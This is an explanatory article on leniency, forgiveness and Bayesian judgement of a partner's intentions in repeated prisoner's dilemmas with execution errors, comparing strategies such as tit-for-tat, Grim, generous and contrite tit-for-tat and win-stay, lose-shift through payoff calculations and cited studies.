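# Forgiveness and the Benefit of the Doubt in Repeated Prisoner's Dilemmas with Uncertain Reputations

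## What does giving the benefit of the doubt mean in a repeated prisoner's dilemma?

The prisoner's dilemma is a game in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect. Each player earns more by defecting, whatever the other does, but both earn less if they both defect than if they both cooperate. In the repeated version, the same two people play many rounds, so each can respond to what the other did in earlier rounds. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma*, the history of the repeated game begins in early 1950, when Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher of the Rand Corporation, an American research institute, persuaded two colleagues to play such a game a hundred times. Economists, biologists and philosophers have since used it to study how people who could gain by cheating one another manage to cooperate.

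Answering in kind works best when each player knows what the other chose, and it becomes harder when chance can change a player's action. Suppose a pair has played six rounds. The partner cooperated in the first five and defected in the sixth, and both players know that chance switches one action in eight to its opposite. The partner may have chosen to defect, or may have chosen to cooperate and had the action switched. The player can't tell which from the defection itself, but still has to choose an action for round seven. The player gives the partner the benefit of the doubt by cooperating again on the ground that the defection may have been an accident.

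### One round and many rounds

In one version of the experiment in *Slow to Anger and Fast to Forgive*, by Fudenberg, Rand and Dreber, a player who cooperates loses 2 points and gives the partner 8, while defecting changes neither player's score. The benefit-to-cost ratio, b/c, is therefore 4.

| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Player cooperates** | 6 each | player −2, partner 8 |
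| **Player defects** | player 8, partner −2 | 0 each |

If the two meet only once, the player does best by defecting. Defecting earns 8 points instead of 6 if the partner cooperates, and 0 instead of −2 if the partner defects. The player gains 2 points either way, because cooperating takes 2 points from whoever does it. The partner has the same incentive, so both defect and get 0, although each would get 6 if both cooperated.

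Repetition can make cooperation the better choice. In this game, there is a known 7/8 chance after each round (the continuation probability) that the same pair plays another, so a pair plays eight rounds on average. Suppose there are no accidents, and the partner cooperates until any defection occurs and then defects forever. A player who cooperates throughout can expect about 48 points (6 in each of eight rounds), while a player who defects at once gets 8 points and then nothing more. Dal Bó and Fréchette (2016), in *On the Determinants of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games*, give the general condition. Players can sustain mutual cooperation only if the continuation probability is at least g/(1+g), where g is the extra gain from defecting on a cooperator (here 2) divided by the gain from mutual cooperation over mutual defection (here 6). For these payoffs the minimum is 1/4, far below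 7/8.

The length of the game has to be uncertain. If both players knew that round ten was the last, neither would have a selfish reason to cooperate in it, because there would be no later round in which to reward or punish anyone. Since nothing in round nine could then change what happened in round ten, neither would have a selfish reason to cooperate in round nine, and so on back to the first round. A random ending blocks this argument but does not guarantee cooperation. If both players defect in every round, neither has a reason to change, because a player who cooperated alone would just lose 2 points.

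### Intentions, actions and what each player sees

The error rate is the known chance, here 1/8, that a player's intended action turns into the opposite one. The partner sees only the actual action, which also determines the points. If both players intend to cooperate, each loses 2 points seven times in eight and receives 8 points seven times in eight, for an average of 7 − 1.75 = 5.25 points a round instead of 6. A player who intends to defect against such a partner averages 6.75. If both intend to defect, accidental cooperation raises each player's average to 0.75, while a player who intends to cooperate with a would-be defector averages −0.75. Intending to defect is thus worth 1.5 points more whatever the partner intends. The game is still a prisoner's dilemma, with slightly smaller differences between payoffs.

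At this rate of accidents, someone who means to cooperate in every round of an eight-round game has about a two-in-three chance of defecting at least once. In the experiment of Fudenberg and colleagues, the computer told players when chance had switched their own action but never whether it had switched their partner's, so a player who defected by accident knew that the partner had not been told. *Cooperation and Punishment Mechanisms in Uncertain and Dynamic Social Networks* (Gallo, Riyanto and colleagues, 2022) calls this condition reputational uncertainty, meaning that others can see the actions a player actually took, some of which may be accidental, but not the intentions behind them.

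It also matters who sees the record of actions. *The Impact of Monitoring in Infinitely Repeated Games* (Aoyagi, Bhaskar and Fréchette, 2015) compares three arrangements. Under perfect monitoring, each player learns exactly what the other chose. Under public monitoring, both players see the same information, which contains errors. Under private monitoring, each player receives an error-prone signal of the partner's action and cannot see the partner's signal. The game with switched actions is one of public monitoring, since both players see both actual actions.

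If the partner meant well in round six but the player saw a defection, the effect of punishing in round seven depends on whether monitoring is public or private. Under public monitoring, the partner knows that the player saw a defection, and so can recognise the player's own defection as punishment. Under private monitoring, the partner doesn't know about the bad signal, so the punishment looks like either an unprovoked betrayal or a faulty signal. A player who is confident of the partner's good intentions therefore has a reason to ignore the bad signal, because, as Aoyagi and colleagues point out, responding to it would probably lead the partner to defect too. But if everybody ignored bad signals, nobody would have a reason to cooperate, so theorists who want to sustain cooperation under private monitoring have to tune the players' responses very finely.

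### Four strategies

A strategy is a complete plan for what to do after any history of play. Four of them recur throughout the literature.

- **Tit-for-tat**: cooperate first, then copy the partner's last action.
- **Tit-for-two-tats**: defect only after the partner has defected twice in a row.
- **Grim**: cooperate until any defection occurs, then defect for ever.
- **Always Defect**: defect in every round, whatever the partner does.

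The 48-point calculation above assumes that the partner plays Grim. Grim is also the oldest of the four strategies in print, or nearly so. John Nash described it, without naming it, in comments on a draft of Flood's report. "Any defection" includes the player's own, so a Grim player whose cooperation misfires also switches to defection. This makes sense against another Grim player, who will do the same.

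The table shows what a player using each strategy would do against one fixed series of moves by the partner, with C for cooperation and D for defection. For simplicity, the player's own actions all come out as intended.

| Round | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Partner's actual action** | C | C | D | C | D | D | C | C |
| **Tit-for-tat** | C | C | C | D | C | D | D | C |
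| **Tit-for-two-tats** | C | C | C | C | C | C | D | C |
| **Grim** | C | C | C | D | D | D | D | D |
| **Always Defect** | D | D | D | D | D | D | D | D |

### Leniency and forgiveness

Fudenberg and colleagues distinguish leniency from forgiveness, two words that people use interchangeably in everyday speech. Leniency means not punishing a first or isolated defection. If the partner plays C, C, D in the first three rounds and the player plays C, C, C, C over four, the player has been lenient about the defection in round three. Forgiveness means returning to cooperation after having punished. If the partner plays C, D, C in the first three rounds and the player plays C, C, D, C over four, the player punished the round-two defection in round three and forgave it in round four.

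A player can be lenient without being forgiving, or forgiving without being lenient. Tit-for-tat is forgiving but not lenient, since it punishes every defection but stops as soon as the partner cooperates. Tit-for-two-tats is both, and Grim is neither. A milder form of Grim, which defects forever after two consecutive rounds containing a defection, is lenient but not forgiving. Letting the first defection pass while punishing the second takes a memory of at least two rounds, which tit-for-tat lacks. Aoyagi and colleagues mention an alternative, which is to punish each defection only with some small probability.

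Strictly, giving the benefit of the doubt means being lenient because a defection may have been noise. Players in the experiment of Fudenberg and colleagues used the phrase this way about an opponent's first defection. Forgiveness does not require doubt, because a player may return to cooperation with someone who certainly meant to cheat if endless punishment would benefit neither of them. But doubt is a further reason to forgive, since the punished player may have done nothing wrong.

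### Punishing by defecting and punishing by leaving

So far the player has been able to punish only by retaliating, that is, by defecting in a later round. Outside the laboratory, people can often leave instead. Wilson and Wu (2016), in *At-Will Relationships*, observe that workers may slow down or strike but may also quit, and that couples argue and make up but sometimes divorce. In their version of the game, either partner may end the partnership, after which both receive a fixed payoff for every remaining round. Ending the partnership is final, so it rules out forgiveness, while retaliation leaves a way back to cooperation.

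The option to leave changes the dilemma. Suppose a player who sits out gets more than the payoff for mutual defection but less than the payoff for mutual cooperation, say 1 point where the table above has 0 and 6. Defecting is then no longer always the best choice, because a player who expects the partner to defect does better by sitting out. Playing is worthwhile only with a partner who seems likely to cooperate, so a partner's record now matters for deciding whether to play at all.

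Leaving has another advantage when there are more than two players. In Gallo and colleagues' study, players belong to groups of twelve, linked in a network, and each must choose a single action towards all linked partners. Retaliating against one defector therefore also harms every cooperator linked to the player, whereas removing the link harms only the defector. The drawback is that players can remove or propose links only when chance gives them the opportunity, so they may have to wait before they can leave a partner.

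In a network, leniency means keeping a link to someone with a poor record, and forgiveness means offering such a person a new link. Gallo and colleagues count a record as poor if the person actually cooperated at most once in the last five rounds. At their error rate of 15 per cent, someone who meant to cooperate in all five rounds would end up with such a record only about twice in a thousand times. A person with four or five defections may have been responding to other people's defections, or may have meant only some of their own. Still, keeping a link to such a person takes much more indulgence than letting one defection pass, although both are called leniency.

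### Two ways to be wrong

A player who cannot see intentions can punish a cooperator who was unlucky or spare a partner who is a defector. With the payoffs above, the first mistake loses more points per round. If the partner meant to cooperate and the player stops cooperating for good, the player gives up 6 points a round, the difference between mutual cooperation and mutual defection, for as long as the game lasts. A milder punishment can also lose many points. If both play tit-for-tat, one accident makes them take turns defecting, and each averages 3 points a round instead of 6 until another accident intervenes. If instead the partner always defects and the player keeps cooperating, the player loses 2 points a round compared with defecting.

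At this benefit-to-cost ratio, needless hostility loses a player three times as many points per round as misplaced trust, but a lower ratio can reverse the order. If a player still gives up 2 points to cooperate but the partner gains only 3, mutual cooperation is worth just 1 point a round to each player. Cooperating with a defector still loses 2 points, so misplaced trust becomes the worse mistake.

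No rule avoids both punishing accidental defections and excusing deliberate ones. A partner who always means to cooperate will defect by accident in any given round with probability 1/8, but in two given consecutive rounds with probability only 1/64. A tit-for-two-tats player, who punishes only after two defections in a row, will therefore rarely punish such a partner. But other players can exploit this patience. Accidents aside, someone who alternates between defecting and cooperating never defects twice in a row and so is never punished. The alternator earns 8 points and 6 points in turn, averaging 7, while the tit-for-two-tats player averages 2. A player could also cooperate in the first round and defect in every later one, hoping that the partner will attribute the defections to error.

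So a player who spares a defector loses more than 2 points a round, because leniency also gives others a reason to defect. *Forgiver triumphs in alternating Prisoner's Dilemma* (2013) supports this with a theoretical analysis of a version of the game where players move in turn. Accidents make forgiveness essential in that version, but exploiters profit from it when cooperation is not valuable enough. Even when cooperation is valuable, forgiveness fails if exploiters already dominate the population.

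## How much should an observed defection change a player's opinion of a partner?

Whether to punish or spare a partner depends partly on how likely it is that the partner meant to defect. The player can calculate that likelihood with Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability from new evidence. In the simplest case, every partner is either a steady cooperator, who intends to cooperate in every round, or a steady defector, who intends to defect in every round. Suppose that the error rate is 1/8 and that, before round one, the player thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that the partner is a steady defector. The 20 per cent is an assumption for illustration, so the results below are not estimates of how real people behave.

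### From one defection to a record

Imagine 100 partners, 20 of them defectors. In round one, seven-eighths of the defectors actually defect, which makes 17.5 on average. One-eighth of the 80 cooperators also defect, by accident, which makes 10. So 17.5 of every 27.5 defections come from defectors, and a defection in round one raises the player's belief that the partner is a defector from 20 per cent to about 64 per cent:

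(7/8 × 0.2) / (7/8 × 0.2 + 1/8 × 0.8) = 0.175 / 0.275 ≈ 0.64

Longer records are easier to handle as odds. A defection is seven times as likely from a defector as from a cooperator (7/8 against 1/8), so each defection multiplies the odds that the partner is a defector by seven, and each cooperation divides them by seven. The odds start at 1 to 4. One defection raises them to 7 to 4, and two in a row raise them to 49 to 4, a probability of about 92 per cent. A cooperation followed by a defection leaves them at 1 to 4, or 20 per cent.

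*Intention Inference Under Execution Noise* (Mahadew and Shock, 2026) derives a simple rule for simulated players judging a single defection by a partner with no history. An accident is the likelier explanation only if, before the defection, the chance that the partner meant to defect was smaller than the error rate. If one action in eight is an error, a player who thinks that 20 per cent of partners are defectors should regard a first-round defection as probably deliberate, but one who thinks that only 10 per cent are should regard it as probably an accident.

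A good record justifies patience because each earlier cooperation has divided the odds that the partner is a defector by seven. If a partner cooperates in five rounds and defects in the sixth, those odds are about 1 to 9,600, and four more defections in a row would bring the probability back up to 20 per cent. Au and Nau (2006), in *Is it Accidental or Intentional?*, illustrate the point with a British officer's story from the trenches of the First World War. A salvo landed while soldiers on both sides were standing in the open, and a German climbed onto his parapet to apologise and blame the Prussian artillery. According to Au and Nau, the British had reason to believe him because the German infantry had until then behaved as if they wanted to keep the peace.

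### A record of five rounds

The same method works for records of fixed length, such as the five-round records in Gallo and colleagues' network experiment, which had an error rate of 15 per cent. At that rate, a defection multiplies the odds by 0.85/0.15, or about 5.7. The table again assumes two types and a 20 per cent prior.

| Cooperations in five rounds | Chance from a steady cooperator | Chance from a steady defector | Belief that the partner is a defector |
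|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 44% | 0.01% | under 0.01% |
| 4 | 39% | 0.2% | 0.1% |
| 3 | 14% | 2.4% | 4% |
| 2 | 2.4% | 14% | 59% |
| 1 | 0.2% | 39% | 98% |
| 0 | 0.01% | 44% | over 99.9% |

A steady defector has a record with at most one cooperation about 84 per cent of the time, compared with about 0.2 per cent for a steady cooperator. Records with two or three cooperations, grouped as one middle category, are equally likely from either type (about 16 per cent), so a player who knows only that the record is in this category should keep the initial belief of 20 per cent. Knowing the exact number helps, since three cooperations are more likely from a cooperator and two from a defector.

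Bad luck can explain a mixed record, but it is unlikely to explain a very bad one. Even a player who initially believes that only one partner in a hundred is a defector should, if a partner cooperates at most once in five rounds, raise the estimated probability that this partner is a defector to nearly 80 per cent. Forgiving such a partner requires a reason other than bad luck.

### Partners who are neither steady cooperators nor steady defectors

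One such reason is that the partner may have been retaliating. Suppose that the well-meaning 80 per cent play tit-for-tat instead of cooperating whatever happens. In round one the partner cooperates, but the player, intending to cooperate, defects by mistake. In round two the partner defects. Both a tit-for-tat player and a steady defector would intend to defect at this point, so the defection is equally likely from either and is no evidence of the partner's type. The player's estimate of the probability that the partner is a steady defector should therefore stay at about 3 per cent, where it stood after the partner cooperated in round one. A player who overlooked the retaliation and applied the two-type calculation would raise it to 20 per cent.

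Au and Nau wrote a program that allows for noise when judging a partner's moves. It learns how the partner usually responds to each combination of moves, for example that the partner always cooperates after both have cooperated. When the partner breaks a rule that has so far held without exception, the program keeps using the old rule for a few rounds. If the odd behaviour stops, the program treats it as noise, and if it persists, as a change in the partner. In a 2005 competition with a 10 per cent error rate, the best version came third among 165 programs, behind two whose teammates sacrificed their own scores to raise theirs. The method works best against partners with regular habits, because only then is a departure noticeable.

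Other partners defect now and then on purpose. With an error rate of 1/8, a partner who means to defect in a quarter of all rounds ends up defecting in about 31 per cent of them. A steady cooperator defects in 12.5 per cent, so the two are hard to tell apart. A player who starts with a 20 per cent suspicion that a partner is an occasional defector, and then sees two defections in eight rounds, should raise it only to 27 per cent. A defection and a cooperation also no longer cancel out. A defection multiplies the odds by 2.5, but a cooperation reduces them by only about a fifth, since this kind of partner usually cooperates too. One of each raises the suspicion from 20 to 33 per cent.

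This may partly explain why people weigh bad acts more heavily than good ones. *A Social Inference Model of Idealization and Devaluation* reviews research in which harmful actions shape impressions of character more than helpful ones do, and one explanation it discusses is that people can do good things for manipulative reasons. Players in laboratory games seem to take advantage of good records. After highly cooperative play, players in Gallo and colleagues' experiment were more likely to defect when errors could hide the defection than when there were no errors. The odds of 1 to 9,600 above are therefore far too generous to a partner who might cooperate for five rounds in order to cheat in the sixth. Real groups contain many such variations, and Fudenberg and colleagues found considerable diversity of strategies in all their treatments.

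A player's intentions can also change during the game, partly because of how the partner has judged them. Mahadew and Shock simulated pairs of players who estimated each other's intentions and learned from experience how long a partner's cooperation tended to last. For records of five rounds, the best rule was to excuse up to two defections. At a 15 per cent error rate, a player who meant to cooperate throughout would pass this test 97.3 per cent of the time, and one who meant to defect throughout would pass 2.7 per cent of the time. Yet the rate of mutual cooperation fell from 80 per cent at an error rate of 5 per cent to 60 per cent at 10 per cent and 25 per cent at 15 per cent.

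The chance that a partner would keep intending to cooperate for five rounds fell from 79 per cent to about 26 per cent, though the players did not get much worse at telling steady cooperators from steady defectors. Once one player mistook an accident for a deliberate defection and retaliated, the other was right to see the retaliation as deliberate and retaliate in turn. Cooperation did not collapse suddenly in this way when one of these players met a tit-for-tat partner, whose rule stayed the same throughout. So the right amount of suspicion depends in part on how suspicious the partner is.

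### How sure does a player need to be?

Whether to keep trusting a partner depends on the payoffs as well as the probability q that the partner is a defector. In the game where cooperating costs 2 points and gives the partner 8, dropping a well-meaning partner loses 6 points a round and trusting a defector loses 2. Trusting is therefore better when (1 − q) × 6 is greater than q × 2, which means when q is below 75 per cent. In general, with benefit b and cost c, the cut-off is 1 − c/b. If the partner gains 3 points instead of 8, the cut-off falls to 33 per cent.

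The calculation assumes that a well-meaning partner would answer lasting defection with defection. A selfish player has no reason to be patient with a partner who would cooperate no matter what, because the player could defect every time and be forgiven.

With these cut-offs, the right response to a given record depends on b. After a defection in round one, the 64 per cent belief justifies cooperating again when b is 8 but not when b is 3. After two defections, the 92 per cent belief justifies it in neither game. For the five-round records in the table, a player should excuse up to three defections when b is 8 and up to two when b is 3. *Observations on Cooperation* (2020) analyses a related case, in which players see a sample of a partner's past behaviour. In that case, one observed defection can leave a player indifferent between cooperating and defecting, while two or more make defection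 the only best reply.

These cut-offs are a little too strict for a player who can wait and see. Take the less favourable game, where b is 3, after a defection in round one. The player could cooperate once more and continue only if the partner then cooperates. With a 7/8 continuation probability, seven more rounds follow this one on average. If the partner is well-meaning, the player gains 1 point now and has a 7/8 chance of keeping a relationship worth 1 point in each later round, for a total of about 7.1. If the partner is a defector, the player loses 2 points now and has a 1/8 chance of being fooled into losing 2 in each later round, for a total of 3.75. Weighted by the 36 and 64 per cent beliefs, the gain is 2.6 points and the loss 2.4, so another try is just worthwhile even though 64 per cent is well above the cut-off. (Accidents shrink all these payoffs by the same proportion, so they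 do not change the comparison.)

Au and Nau make a similar argument for their program. A player who waits to see whether a defection was accidental loses a few points if it was deliberate, but two players who have started defecting against each other find it hard to get back to cooperation.

### Why some misjudgements last

A player who wrongly trusts a defector soon sees more defections and can change course, but one who wrongly distrusts a cooperator may never discover the mistake. If the distrustful player refuses to deal with the partner, they have no further actions to observe. If the two have to keep playing and the player defects, a partner who plays tit-for-tat will defect in return and look just like a defector.

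Psychologists have found the same asymmetry outside the prisoner's dilemma. In *Why So Cynical?*, participants watched short videos of people and decided whether to trust each of them in an economic game. They generally underestimated how trustworthy these people were, even when paid for accuracy. Participants who learned how every person would have behaved became less cynical than those who learned only about the people they had trusted. Psychologie Aktuell's *If only we knew how trustworthy we are* gives another possible explanation, that people err on the side of distrust to avoid costly mistakes. That would amount to a low cut-off, whereas the lack of feedback would leave people with wrong beliefs whatever their cut-off.

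*Why Most People Disapprove of Me* (2005) argues that bad first impressions last longer than good ones because people avoid those they think badly of, and that bad impressions are more likely to change when people have to keep meeting. *Why Good Experience Can End Joint Activity* (2026) shows in a theoretical model, which is not a prisoner's dilemma, that partners can stop an activity that would still benefit both on average. They then get no further evidence about each other's preferences, so the loss can last long after the experience that caused it.

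There is some evidence that people partly make up for judging others too harshly. Siegel, Mathys and colleagues (2018), in *Beliefs about bad people are volatile*, argue that mistaking good people for bad ones damages relationships where people sometimes make mistakes. They found that people hold bad impressions less firmly than good ones, which makes it easier to forgive someone who turns out better than expected. But this helps only if the two people are still in contact.

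Gorkem and Bingol (2021), in *Optimism brings accurate perception in Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, simulated cooperators and defectors, and let the cooperators refuse to play. Before each game, a cooperator judged its opponent using its own limited memory or recommendations from others, and played if it thought the opponent likely enough to cooperate. Its optimism depended on the threshold for "likely enough" and on a tolerance setting that made it more patient.

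Optimistic cooperators played more games against defectors, but they ended up with more accurate opinions of their opponents. When a cooperator mistook a defector for a cooperator, it played again and saw more defections, which corrected the mistake. When it mistook another cooperator for a defector, it refused to play and so never saw the evidence that would have corrected its opinion.

The simulation leaves out the main argument against optimism, that leniency gives others a reason to defect. Its agents have fixed types, so defectors don't defect more when cooperators become easier to fool, and cooperators never retaliate.

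## Which forgiving strategies does theory support when errors happen?

When partners can react to being forgiven, a forgiving strategy has to recover from accidents without making deliberate defection worthwhile. To check this, theorists assume that two players use the same strategy in a game with errors, then calculate how many points the pair loses to accidents and whether either player would gain by switching strategies. Unless stated otherwise, the numbers below are for the game in which a player who cooperates loses 2 points and gives the partner 8, the continuation probability is 7/8 and the error rate is 1/8.

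### What one accident does

Suppose players A and B use the same strategy and both cooperate in rounds one and two. In round three, A means to cooperate but defects by accident, and no other errors occur. Each cell shows A's actual action, then B's.

| Both players use | Round 3 | Round 4 | Round 5 | Round 6 | Round 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Tit-for-tat** | D, C | C, D | D, C | C, D | D, C |
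| **Grim** | D, C | D, D | D, D | D, D | D, D |
| **Tit-for-two-tats** | D, C | C, C | C, C | C, C | C, C |
| **Contrite tit-for-tat** | D, C | C, D | C, C | C, C | C, C |
| **Win-stay, lose-shift** | D, C | D, D | C, C | C, C | C, C |

Under tit-for-tat, one accidental defection makes the players take turns defecting until another accident occurs. If the player about to defect cooperates by mistake, both players return to cooperating, but if the player about to cooperate defects by mistake, both defect until yet another accident.

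Making errors rarer doesn't help tit-for-tat in the long run. If a tit-for-tat player's partner cooperated in the last round with probability x, the player now cooperates with probability 7/8 × x + 1/8 × (1 − x), and the only value of x that stays the same from round to round is one half. This holds at any error rate, because rarer errors start fewer feuds but also end fewer. *The Optimal Level of Generosity in a Selfish, Uncertain Environment* (Molander, 1985) showed that the performance of tit-for-tat deteriorates drastically at arbitrarily low levels of noise. Tit-for-tat does better in short games, since a pair starts out cooperating and may finish before much goes wrong. Over a game that lasts eight rounds on average, two tit-for-tat players expect about 31 points each, compared with 42 for two players who always mean to cooperate.

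Grim does worse. In any round, both actions come out as intended with probability 7/8 × 7/8 = 49/64, so the chance of at least one accident is 15/64. The first accident therefore happens after about 4.3 rounds (64/15) on average, and cooperation never returns. Two Grim players average about 20 points each.

Grim can fail even without errors. Axelrod (2000), in *On Six Advances in Cooperation Theory*, reports that it came seventh of 14 and then 52nd of 62 in his two tournaments for computer programs playing the repeated prisoner's dilemma. In the second, it ranked lowest of the 39 entries that never defected first. Some opponents defected occasionally to see what they could get away with, and Grim then defected for the rest of the game. The threat of endless punishment might have deterred them, but they could not know about it in advance.

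### Why tit-for-tat is not an equilibrium

A strategy is an equilibrium if a player whose partner uses it cannot do better by switching to another. Grim is an equilibrium in the noisy game, even though it scores poorly, because a player facing Grim has a lot to lose by defecting. Tit-for-tat is not an equilibrium, as a short calculation shows.

Suppose the partner plays tit-for-tat. A player who intends to cooperate instead of defect loses 1.5 points this round. This raises the chance that the partner sees a cooperation by 3/4, and so raises the chance that the partner actually cooperates next round by 3/4 × 3/4 = 9/16. That cooperation is worth 8 points to the player, and there is a 7/8 chance of a next round, so the expected gain is about 3.9 points, which exceeds the 1.5 lost. This calculation doesn't depend on the partner's last move, so the player also does better by cooperating right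 after the partner defects, when tit-for-tat requires retaliation.

If the partner gains only 3 points from a cooperation, the return falls to 1.48 points, just under the cost, and the player should defect every time. So the best reply to tit-for-tat is either to always cooperate or to always defect. Fudenberg and colleagues also find that, against tit-for-tat, unconditional defectors do better at a benefit-to-cost ratio of 1.5, while unconditional cooperators do better at 2, 2.5 and 4.

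### Forgiving at random

The simplest way to handle errors is to forgive some defections. A player using generous tit-for-tat always cooperates after the opponent cooperates, and cooperates with some fixed probability q after a defection. Molander showed that a suitable q remedies the damage from errors without exposing the player to exploitation. Martin Nowak and Karl Sigmund found a similar strategy by simulation in 1992.

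The limit on q comes from two ways of taking advantage. Write T for the payoff from defecting on a cooperator, R for mutual cooperation, P for mutual defection and S for cooperating with a defector. A partner who defects once and then returns to cooperation gains T − R immediately and, with probability 1 − q, loses R − S in the next round. This is not worth doing if q is at most 1 − (T − R)/(R − S). A partner who always defects averages qT + (1 − q)P a round, which is no better than R if q is at most (R − P)/(T − P). Generous tit-for-tat uses the smaller of the two limits. When cooperating simply costs c and gives b, the two are equal:

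q = 1 − c/b

The player forgives three in four defections when the benefit is 8 and the cost is 2, and one in three when the benefit is 3 and the cost is the same.

This formula applies to very long games with very rare errors. In a noisy game of about eight rounds, the threat of retaliation is weaker because the game may end before the next round and an error may change either player's action. The calculation used for tit-for-tat here gives a limit of 1 − c/(0.656 × b), where 0.656 is 7/8 × 3/4. The highest safe rate of forgiveness falls from 75 to 62 per cent when b/c is 4. It is 24 per cent when b/c is 2, and no forgiveness is safe when b/c is 1.5. Two players who both forgive at the 62 per cent limit can expect 40 points each, nearly as many as two players who always mean to cooperate.

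The drawback of generosity at the limit is that a partner who defects in every round earns exactly as much as one who always cooperates, so a selfish partner has no reason to choose one over the other. If a player overestimates b, and so forgives a little too often, permanent defection becomes the partner's best choice.

Generous players also need stricter players to displace defectors first. *The Calculus of Selfishness* (Sigmund, 2010) describes simulations in which players in a large population start with random probabilities of cooperating after a partner cooperates and after a partner defects, and copy those who score well. Near-unconditional defectors take over at first. A small group close to tit-for-tat may then displace them, and more generous players spread only after that, because generous tit-for-tat could not have beaten the defectors on its own.

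### Accepting punishment

Contrite tit-for-tat, which the economist Robert Sugden proposed in 1986, ends the feud by having the player who defected by mistake accept retaliation and cooperate. Each player starts in good standing, loses it by defecting on a partner in good standing, and regains it by cooperating. A player defects only when their own standing is good and their partner's is bad.

In the table, A defects by accident in round three and falls into bad standing. B's defection in round four is justified, so B stays in good standing. A accepts the punishment by cooperating in that round, which restores A's good standing, and both cooperate in round five. A earns 8 and then −2 over the two rounds, while B earns −2 and then 8, so the punishment repays B in full. Two contrite players can each expect about 39 points.

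Sigmund shows that, when games are endless and errors rare, contrite tit-for-tat is always a best reply to itself. It is also as good as tit-for-tat at invading a population of defectors. But it depends on both players agreeing about who is in bad standing. Under public monitoring they do, because both see the same actual actions. If one player misperceives an action, each may think the other is the offender, and they can go on defecting against each other, both believing they are justified. A contrite population can also become vulnerable over time, because unconditional cooperators do about as well in it as contrite players and can multiply by chance until defectors are able to exploit them.

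Whether generosity or contrition works better depends on whether the other players have adapted to noise. Wu and Axelrod (1995), in *How to Cope with Noise in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, compared the two using tournaments, simulated evolution and theoretical analysis. Generous tit-for-tat was highly effective against players who had not adapted to noise, but contrite tit-for-tat was even better against those who had, because it restored cooperation quickly without the risk of exploitation. This makes sense because a contrite player corrects only its own errors and relies on its partner to do the same.

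### Repeating what worked

A player using win-stay, lose-shift cooperates if both players did the same thing in the last round and defects if they did different things. This means the player repeats the last action after one of the two better payoffs (8 or 6) and changes it after one of the two worse payoffs (0 or −2), which gives the strategy its name. Nowak and Sigmund made the case for this strategy, also called Pavlov or perfect tit-for-tat, in 1993.

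A's accidental defection earns A 8 and B −2, so A defects again and B switches to defection. Both then earn 0, so both switch back to cooperation. Neither player has to know who caused the error, so the strategy also recovers when one of them misperceives an action.

One round of mutual defection is a mild punishment, though, and it deters defection only when the benefit of cooperation is large relative to its cost. According to the appendix by Fudenberg and colleagues, when cooperating gives the partner 8 points, a player whose partner uses the strategy expects 35.1 points from following it too and 34.4 from defecting once before returning to it. When cooperating gives the partner only 5 points, defecting once is better, with 17.9 points against 17.6. The two options are equally good at a benefit-to-cost ratio of about 3.

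Win-stay, lose-shift also does badly against a steady defector. The player gets 0, switches to cooperation, gets −2, switches back, and so cooperates every other round. But a win-stay, lose-shift player who discovers by accident that the partner never retaliates will keep defecting, which prevents unconditional cooperators from multiplying. Sigmund calculates the long-run shares of these three strategies in a population of 100 that contains no others and in which new strategies rarely appear. At a ratio of 4, win-stay, lose-shift accounts for 90 per cent of the population, but at 2.5, defectors account for 80 per cent. Adding tit-for-tat players, who are better at displacing defectors, raises the share of win-stay, lose-shift to 95 per cent at a ratio of 4 and 50 per cent at 2.5.

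The strategy does less well in other settings. Wu and Axelrod concluded that it is not robust. Its success also depends on simultaneous moves. Sigmund finds that if the players take turns, one accident leaves two players using the strategy each defecting twice for every time they cooperate, and they may need several more accidents to break this pattern.

### Waiting for a second defection

Tit-for-two-tats ignores a single accidental defection, so the table has no defections after round three. But a player who alternates between cooperating and defecting can exploit it, because that player never defects twice in a row.

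Errors make alternating between cooperation and defection slightly riskier against tit-for-two-tats, but not enough to deter it. If a player with a clean record defects once on purpose and then means to cooperate, the partner will retaliate only if the player's next action is a defection by mistake, which has a 1/8 chance. The deliberate defection therefore raises the chance of retaliation by less than 10 percentage points. The player would lose about 6 points to retaliation two rounds later, so the expected loss is about 0.4 points, compared with a gain of 1.5. Fudenberg and colleagues find that tit-for-two-tats is not an equilibrium at any of their four benefit-to-cost ratios. A much larger benefit from cooperation would make the first defection unprofitable, but players would then also do better to keep cooperating after a partner's two defections, when the strategy calls for punishment.

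The lenient version of Grim, which punishes only after two consecutive rounds containing a defection, does better. Without errors this is not an equilibrium, because the first defection goes unpunished. A player can defect in round one, cooperate from then on, and earn 50 points instead of 48.

With errors, a first defection is risky because one accident could then lead to permanent defection. In the appendix by Fudenberg and colleagues, a player can expect 34.1 points when the last round was clean, 29.4 when it contained a defection, and 6 once cooperation has ended. Deliberately defecting from a clean record gains 1.5 points now but makes the drop from 34.1 to 29.4 much more likely, which lowers the expected future payoff by about 2.7. Errors therefore make leniency workable, whereas without them players could exploit it. The strategy is an equilibrium at this benefit-to-cost ratio for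 error rates between about 3 and 28 per cent. Below that range, a second accident is too unlikely to deter deliberate defection. The range widens as the ratio rises.

### Comparing the strategies

The table gives each player's expected points when both use the same strategy. Fudenberg and colleagues provide the values for tit-for-tat, Grim, lenient Grim and win-stay, lose-shift, and the other values are calculated with the same method. Generous tit-for-tat forgives at the highest safe rate for each error rate.

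| Both players use | No errors | Error rate 1/16 | Error rate 1/8 | Equilibrium at 1/8? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Always cooperate** | 48 | 45 | 42 | No |
| **Generous tit-for-tat** | 48 | 44 | 40 | Only just |
| **Contrite tit-for-tat** | 48 | 43 | 39 | Yes |
| **Win-stay, lose-shift** | 48 | 41 | 35 | Yes |
| **Lenient Grim** | 48 | 42 | 34 | Yes |
| **Tit-for-tat** | 48 | 35 | 31 | No |
| **Grim** | 48 | 26 | 20 | Yes |
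| **Always Defect** | 0 | 3 | 6 | Yes |

At ratios of 2 and 2.5, neither win-stay, lose-shift nor lenient Grim is still an equilibrium, but ordinary Grim is. A harsher punishment can sustain cooperation when the players gain less from cooperating, although they then lose more from each accident.

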